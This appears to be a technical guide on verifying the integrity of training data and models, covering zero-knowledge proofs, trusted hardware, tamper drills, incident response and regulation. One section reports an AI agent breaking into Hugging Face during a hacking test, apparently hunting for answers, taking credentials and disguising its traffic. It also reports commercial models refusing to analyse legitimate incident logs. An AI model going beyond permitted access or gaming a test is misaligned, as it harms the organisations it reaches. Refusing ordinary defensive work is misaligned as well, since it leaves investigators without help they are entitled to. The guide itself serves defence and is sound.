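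Random questions work because checking a calculation can be far easier than repeating it. For example, a verifier can test a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by the same random list of numbers. If the product is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use a related method on the hidden numbers. When a function is awkward to express as arithmetic, they look up its results in a table of correct values.

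Proving every training step is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model of only 10 million parameters. Most newer systems reduce the work with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and fine-tunes only a small set of added weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA fine-tuning steps for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

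*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a proof that covers the whole path from dataset to finished model. The proof shows that each batch came from a committed dataset, that the trainer followed the declared settings, and that the run stayed within limits on sensitive kinds of data. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of about 4 megabytes.

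| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, and that its batch came from the dataset | Not stated | 17–31 s |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on text an auditor chose | 0.1–13 billion | 131 s for the largest, plus a one-off commitment |

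Checking a proof takes less than four seconds in all of these systems, but the computation needed to make one is the obstacle. According to Xia and colleagues' survey, Liao and colleagues' method needs about 1,000 times as much computation as the training step itself. If Larkfield fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model one record at a time, three passes over its million records would take almost 12 years to prove on one GPU, not including the time to compute the commitments.

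Akgül and colleagues report figures that look much better, but they never name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. Their standard setup uses 64 examples per step, so each proof apparently covers far more text than Liao and colleagues' and takes a fraction of the time. Without the model's size, readers can't tell whether the method is better or the model is much smaller. The proofs rejected every altered setting in the steps they covered. In a simulation with 200 participants, where auditors checked 5 per cent of the steps, up to 5 per cent of altered learning rates escaped detection after two rounds. The approximations in the proofs also made the fine-tuned models slightly worse at predicting text.

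Liang and colleagues save computation by not proving the training. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The trainer can't tune the model to the test text because it commits before seeing that text, but the proof doesn't show which data produced the model. A model trained on the wrong dataset would pass if it scored well, and so would one with a backdoor if the auditor's text did not contain the trigger. The reported times are totals from separate tests of the main operations on artificial data, because the prototype did not run a complete audit.

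### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operating system and administrators should not be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the processor computes a digest of the program's code and signs it with a hardware-protected key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed report is the remote attestation mentioned earlier, and a verifier can check it from anywhere.

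An attestation report shows that a genuine processor started a particular program, but it doesn't on its own show which data the program read. To show that, the program has to compute digests of the dataset, settings and finished weights, and include them in a statement that the processor signs. Someone also has to review the program, because the processor will attest to a faulty one too.

A verifier should ask how much of the training took place inside the protected area. In Akgül and colleagues' test, the protected area enforced the rules for choosing data and attested that the software doing this was unmodified, but most of the training calculations ran outside it. This setup added 3 to 6 per cent to the running time. That figure is for a protected area on an ordinary processor, so it is a poor guide to the slowdown from protecting the training itself.

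Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a protected mode of their own. Calculations on the GPU run at close to normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. A job that keeps its data on one GPU therefore slows down only a little, while training across many GPUs can slow down more. Larkfield should time a short job with the mode on and off before deciding whether to use it.

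Physical access is the main known weakness. Researchers have placed cheap devices between a processor and its memory chips, watched or altered the encrypted traffic, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran in a protected area. Other attacks infer secrets from timing or power use. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine, so this method works best when the trainer rents the hardware from a provider with no reason to help it cheat, and is much weaker when the trainer owns the machines.

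### Choosing a method

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | Largest model shown | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled segments, as in Nguyen and colleagues | That the trainer committed to the checkpoints before the draw | The share of the run repeated, plus storage | 0.5 million parameters | Changes confined to a few segments, or within the tolerance |
| Memorisation tests, from Choi and colleagues | The data and checkpoints the trainer hands over | From 1.3% of training | 1 billion | Added data and small changes |
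| Step-by-step records, from Liu and Sharma | A program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion | Changes confined to a few steps; a forged program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step, from Liao and colleagues | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, one step | Any step the trainer leaves out of the proof |
| Trusted execution environment | The manufacturer, and whoever has physical access | 3–6% in one partial test | Not stated in that test | Physical attacks; flaws in the attested program |

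None of these methods would object to false labels that were already in the declared dataset.

A team with ordinary resources can already re-run segments of a training run, since this requires only saved checkpoints, a fixed seed and a second person with access to similar GPUs. The method is not limited to the small models Nguyen and colleagues tested, but larger models need more storage and their own tolerance.

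Suppose Larkfield trains with LoRA, using 64 records per step. Three passes over its data take about 47,000 steps, or 940 segments of 50 steps. If LoRA adds 40 million weights to the model, a checkpoint of those weights and the optimizer's working values takes about 0.5 gigabytes, so the whole series takes under 500 gigabytes. Saving the full model each time could take a hundred times as much space.

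When the run ends, Larkfield sends the regulator a Merkle root over the checkpoints and the list of batches. The regulator picks 29 segments at random, about 3 per cent of the training, and reruns them at Larkfield's office so that the claims never leave the building. The regulator also checks digests to confirm that the first checkpoint is the published model, that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint is the model in use.

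This would probably catch a run that used the wrong dataset throughout, because almost every segment would fail. If an engineer had planted 250 claims in a single segment, it would have only a 3 per cent chance of drawing that segment. For a model that decides real claims, Larkfield could have all 940 segments re-run. That costs about as much as the original fine-tuning, but the segments can run in parallel on as many machines as the company will rent.

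## Testing the controls and responding when a check fails

Larkfield's digests, signatures, provenance records and tamper-evident log can each stop working without anyone noticing. If an engineer moves the dataset to a new folder and the nightly check still reads the old one, the check will pass every night. To find out whether a control works, the team has to deliberately make a change that it should detect.

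### Planting harmless changes

In a tamper drill, one person secretly makes harmless changes and the rest of the team responds as if they were real.

| Planted change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Flip one label in a stored file | The nightly check names the file, and training on the dataset stops |
| Replace a shard with an older, genuine version | The same; a check that asks only whether someone once approved the file would miss this |
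| Delete an entry from a copy of the log, and give that copy to the auditor's program | The consistency proof fails |
| Offer a branch office an unsigned copy of the model, and another signed with an unapproved key | The loading program refuses both |
| Mix 50 wrongly labelled claims into a batch before Larkfield accepts it | A second labelling finds some of them, and digests find none |

The last change makes the results less misleading, because a team that tests only its digests may score 100 per cent and still accept bad data. If Larkfield relabels a random 5 per cent of each batch, it has about a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 50 claims.

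Before the drill, the person planting the changes writes a list of them and gives its digest to the auditor. The list shows whether an unexpected change belongs to the drill, and it stops an insider from later passing off a real edit as a test. After the drill, the team restores the files and confirms that the dataset's Merkle root is back to its earlier value.

The team should measure three things, starting with the share of test changes that the controls catch. Even if they catch 20 out of 20, the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent, because controls with that rate would catch all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The changes should be spread across different folders, training jobs and branch offices, because most misses happen in places the digest check does not cover. Flipping 20 labels in one file would reveal much less, because a working check catches every change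 in the files it covers.

The second is speed. The team records when the change happened, when the alert appeared and when someone stopped the affected work. A nightly check takes 12 hours on average to detect a change made at a random time. The delay after the alert depends on who is available, so the team should run at least one drill at a weekend.

The third is the number of false alarms, which the team can count during normal work. If there is one false alarm every 50 nights and real tampering happens once in ten years, staff will see about 73 false alarms for each real one, and an engineer who dismisses every alarm unread will nearly always be right. The team should trace each false alarm to its cause, such as a program that rewrites line endings, and fix it.

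### Controls that fail in ordinary use

Some failed checks only produce a warning. The training program writes "digest mismatch" in a log of several thousand lines and carries on, often because a developer set it up that way while testing. Larkfield should count a planted change as caught only if the run stops.

Another common fault is storing the manifest beside the data. To test for it, the tester uses a storage administrator's permissions to change a file and update its manifest entry to match. If the check still passes, the reference value is not protected from someone who can change the data.

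Downloaders may ignore published hashes or, like img2dataset, check them only if the user turns that option on. The team can test for this by serving one altered file from a test server and seeing whether the downloader keeps it.

Exceptions also tend to outlive their purpose. An engineer may exempt a folder from checking during a migration, or let an unsigned model through for an urgent release, and then forget to remove the exception. Every exception needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Where possible, it should cover a single digest rather than a file name, because a different file may later have the same name.

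Finally, a check can report no mismatches because it compared no files, for example if the manifest is empty or the folder name is wrong. The nightly result should therefore include a count, such as "1,000 of 1,000 files match", and a separate program should raise an alarm if no result arrives.

### What to do first when a check fails

The order of the response matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence.

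1. **Stop.** Pause any training or release that uses the artifact, and return live models that may depend on it to an earlier version. Disconnect suspect machines from the network but leave them running, because switching them off erases their memory.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the altered files and the logs before anyone repairs anything, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs and backups. Give a digest of the copies to someone outside the team.
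3. **Locate the change.** Repeat the check on a second machine to rule out a faulty processor. Then use the manifest or Merkle tree to find what differs, and compare it with a clean copy.
4. **Decide between accident and attack.** If the evidence is unclear, assume an attack, because changing passwords needlessly costs less than leaving an intruder in place.
5. **Find the affected models.** Trace forward through the provenance records from the earliest time the change could have happened, which may be long before the check failed.
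6. **Restore.** Close the route the attacker used, then restore a copy that matches the reference digest.
7. **Retrain or withdraw.** Replace every affected model that is in use, unless the team can show that the change did not matter.

The NSA recommends a strict version of the first step for databases with a certificate. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run opens it, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database. Larkfield can easily do this because a full check takes seconds. A laboratory renting 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each would lose $20,000 for every idle hour, and damaged files are routine at that scale. It could instead decide in advance to return the run to the last checkpoint saved before the damaged shard was read, and continue without that shard while staff investigate. A mismatch in the code or the starting weights should still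 stop the run.

### An incident at Larkfield

On 2 March, an engineer corrects the text encoding in files 401 to 450 and exempts them from digest checks during the work. The team signs a new manifest that evening, but nobody removes the exemption until a review of old exceptions on 14 April. The next check covers all the files again.

| Time on 15 April | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The nightly check runs | 998 of 1,000 files match; files 412 and 437 do not |
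| 02:01 | The checking program blocks new training and phones the engineer on call | One run is in progress |
| 02:20 | The engineer pauses the run and repeats the check on a second machine | The same two files fail |
| 02:50 | The engineer suspends backup deletion and copies the files and logs | 30 nightly backups exist, four of them from before the change |
| 03:40 | The team compares the records with a clean backup | 64 labels differ, all changed from "investigate" to "pay" |
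| 07:30 | The team checks the log against the auditor's saved roots and searches it | The backup program's account wrote to both files at 23:14 on 19 March |
| 08:30 | The team traces the files forward | Three affected runs: the live model, an unreleased test model and the paused run |
| 08:45 | Branch offices return to the previous model | All offices confirm its digest before opening |
| 11:15 | The team changes the stolen credentials and restores the files | 1,000 of 1,000 files match |

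The four clean backups would have disappeared within four more nights, because Larkfield keeps each backup for only 30 days. Suspending deletion saved them.

The team can safely return to the previous model. Its provenance record lists the digest of every file as the training program read it on 10 March, and the digests of files 412 and 437 match the manifest. The live model's record, from 25 March, has different digests for both files. This evidence had been in Larkfield's records for three weeks, but the exemption stopped the program from comparing the digests.

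Such a consistent pattern rules out a bad disk, and all 64 claims involve one repair shop. The investigators' files rule out an honest change by an employee who used the wrong account by mistake after the shop was cleared, because investigators had confirmed fraud in 58 of the claims and were still working on the other six. The backup program also had no job scheduled at 23:14. The team concludes that someone used the backup program's account deliberately, though it does not yet know who.

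The attacker changed the labels on 64 of the 70 claims from this shop that had been labelled "investigate". The team therefore retrains the model on the restored files, although a manager suggests keeping the live model because only 0.0064 per cent of all the labels in the dataset have changed.

Larkfield also has to correct decisions the model has already made. The live model had sorted 9,200 claims since its release on 27 March. These included 83 from the shop, and it marked 79 of them "pay". The previous model marks only 31 of the same 83 "pay", but it makes mistakes too, so investigators read all 83. On the other 9,117 claims, the two models' results differ about as often as those of any two versions, so the team finds no sign of a wider effect.

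The engineer paused training 19 minutes after the alert, but the altered labels had been in place for 26 days. If the exemption had expired on 3 March, the nightly check would have found the change less than three hours after it happened.

### Why the speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause

A failed digest check shows that stored data has changed. Other alarms, such as a rise in the share of claims a model marks "pay", are less definite. The NSA's rule of thumb for these is that gradual change is more likely to be data drift, in which the data a model receives moves away from the data it learned from. It considers abrupt and dramatic change more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

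The guidance's own examples of drift do not fit this rule. One is a change of units from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight. Another is a company merger, which can suddenly change who uses which data. At Larkfield, a hailstorm could double claims for dented roofs in a week.

The rule also does not account for how common innocent changes are. Suppose that in a year Larkfield sees 40 abrupt changes with innocent causes and two attacks, both of which cause abrupt changes. Only 2 of the 42 abrupt changes, or about 5 per cent, are attacks.

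The rule does not detect attackers who make changes slowly. If someone changed one label a night for 64 nights, the share of records labelled "investigate" would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.9936 per cent. A backdoor might not show up in routine measurements at all.

Abruptness is a good reason to look quickly, but the cause has to come from other evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests a fault or drift | Suggests tampering |
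|---|---|---|
| Stored files compared with the manifest | All match, or the damage is unreadable | Readable values with a new meaning |
| Pattern of the differences | Scattered, or next to each other on one disk | All favour one person, company or outcome |
| Previous model run on the same new inputs | Its results shift too, so the inputs have changed | Only the new model's results shift |
| Log around the time of the change | A software update, a storm, disk errors | An unusual account, or missing entries |

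No row in the table is conclusive, because an attacker can damage a file to make it look like a disk fault, and legitimate retraining can also change only the new model's results.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

After an intrusion, showing that nothing changed is much harder than finding one altered file. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent entered through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models had been taking a hacking test and were apparently looking for the answers.

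In its disclosure, Hugging Face made a weaker claim about public artifacts than about its own software. It said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (the apps it hosts), but described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". Finding no evidence means only that a search turned up nothing, whereas verification implies a comparison with something known to be good. The company did not explain how it carried out either check. It also left open whether the agent had reached customer or partner data, and which model had powered the agent.

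Hugging Face followed with a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. The agent had accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and had read some records of search queries. The company found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

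According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the container images and packages for the company's own software matched their expected digests. The agent had obtained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

Hugging Face could make that comparison because it had produced the packages itself, but its public models and datasets come from users. If the finding about them rests on the agent's recorded actions, it is only as complete as the record. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from its own logs and those of an outside machine that the agent had taken over. The agent had also disguised its traffic, and noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets found after decoding. This is a good reason to preserve raw logs.

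Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the absence of bulk copying in the logs the company reviewed does not prove that nothing left its systems. By 16 August, Dubach had found no published results from the outside assessment OpenAI had promised. The agent's aim probably limited the damage too. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini said the agent had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation. An intruder with the same access who wanted to poison models might have behaved very differently.

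noze explains that several of the company's security tools detected the agent and raised alerts, but nobody gave the alerts enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Its investigators had also planned to use commercial AI models to analyse the logs, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises others to have one ready before an incident.

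Larkfield can check its downloaded model without relying on these findings. If it recorded the model's digest before the campaign began on 9 July, it can compare that digest with the digest of the file now on the site.

### What an assessor can demand

An auditor, customer or regulator should ask for evidence that the company could not have prepared specially for the visit.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
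|---|---|---|
| Is the approved model in use? | A digest in the release notes | The assessor computes the digest at a branch office and compares it with the signed value |
| Has the data changed since approval? | Last night's passing result | The assessor picks random files and checks them against a root that an outsider already held |
| Which data produced the model? | A written description | A signed record from the training platform, and a re-run of segments the assessor picks |
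| Do the controls work? | A policy document | Drill results that include the misses, and a change planted by the assessor |
| What has the company exempted? | "Nothing" | A dated list that matches the checking program's settings |
| Can it recover? | A statement that backups exist | Staff restore a file while the assessor watches, and its digest matches |

The assessor should also ask about past failures, because a company with thousands of disks that reports no failed checks in a year has probably not been running the checks.

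The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. A provider that has never looked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate, so the buyer should ask what the provider searched for, how, and what it found.

### Official guidance and the law

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners lists ten practices. The most relevant to data integrity are tracking provenance, verifying data in storage and transit, signing each revision, limiting access and repeating risk assessments. The guidance also recommends signing a dataset when it enters the organisation, and verifying and validating the system again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. It is voluntary and does not rank the practices, so a small team has to decide where to start.

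The guidance refers readers to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for detailed requirements. Control SI-7 covers tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and the response to those changes. AU-9 covers protecting logs, and IR-3 covers testing incident response. In August 2025, NIST began adapting the catalogue to AI, including fine-tuned models and AI agents, in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI.

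The EU AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they operate. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires the systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of data and pre-trained models.

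Article 12 covers events that occur while the AI system is running, so a company could comply without logging who changed its training data. It also does not require the log to be tamper-evident. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to investigate an attacker who changes one label a night.

The start dates have moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

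| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the current text of the Act with the amendments marked.

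The delay does not cover the Act's separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and include adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The amendments also give the EU's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and retain whatever data and documents the office considers necessary. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. A company that receives such an order must be able to suspend automatic deletion quickly, as Larkfield's engineer did.

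If Larkfield operated in the EU, its claims model would probably not be high-risk. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but Larkfield's model sorts claims for accidents and losses. Its lawyers should confirm this, especially if the company starts using the model for health claims.

### Where to start

A small team should begin with the steps that are cheap now and impossible to do later.

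1. **Keep a private copy of every outside dataset and model, and store a SHA-256 manifest in a separate account.** This takes an afternoon, and nobody can compute last month's digests from data that has since changed.
2. **Make the training and loading programs stop on a mismatch.** A manifest is useless if no program compares it with the files.
3. **Refer to outside code and models by digest or exact commit.** The security company Snyk describes an attack on 19 March 2026 in which someone redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a popular security-scanning tool, to malicious code. The scan still ran, so the affected pipelines seemed normal. Projects that named an exact commit from before the attack would not have followed the redirected tags.
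4. **Keep backups for longer than the longest gap between checks, and practise restoring one.** A digest can reveal damage but cannot repair it.
5. **Record the inputs, code and settings of every run automatically.** People cannot reliably reconstruct these details months later.
6. **Require a second person to approve changes to accepted data, and send the manifest's digest to an outsider each week.** This protects against insiders, but it also slows work, so it can wait until the basic checks run smoothly.
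7. **Sign released models.** Signatures become important once other offices or customers load the models.

The team should run a drill after adding each step, since planting a flipped label takes only a few minutes. The team can leave out zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments unless a customer or regulator asks for them.

A frontier laboratory probably computes digests already, but it has far more people, programs and AI agents that could bypass them, so it should start with access controls.

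| Step | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| 1. Reduce write access, including that of automated accounts and AI agents | One powerful account can defeat many other controls; noze reports that a configuration error at Hugging Face let a single stolen credential control several internal clusters |
| 2. Put manifests, signing keys and logs under separate administrators, with outside witnesses | Later evidence is worth little if one administrator can rewrite it |
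| 3. Staff the response day and night, and have a separate team run unannounced drills | An agent can take thousands of actions in a day |
| 4. Have the training platform sign a record of every run, out of reach of the jobs themselves | The record has to exist before the next large run starts |
| 5. Screen training data before computing its digests | Poison that enters a large run may be very expensive to remove |
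| 6. Check each shard as the program reads it, and repeat some training steps on other hardware | Large runs use enough machines for rare faults to become common |
| 7. Verify the weights whenever a server loads them, and secure the servers' firmware | A laboratory may run copies of one model on thousands of machines |
| 8. Let outsiders re-run parts of the training | This costs the most, and it depends on the checkpoints and records from the earlier steps |
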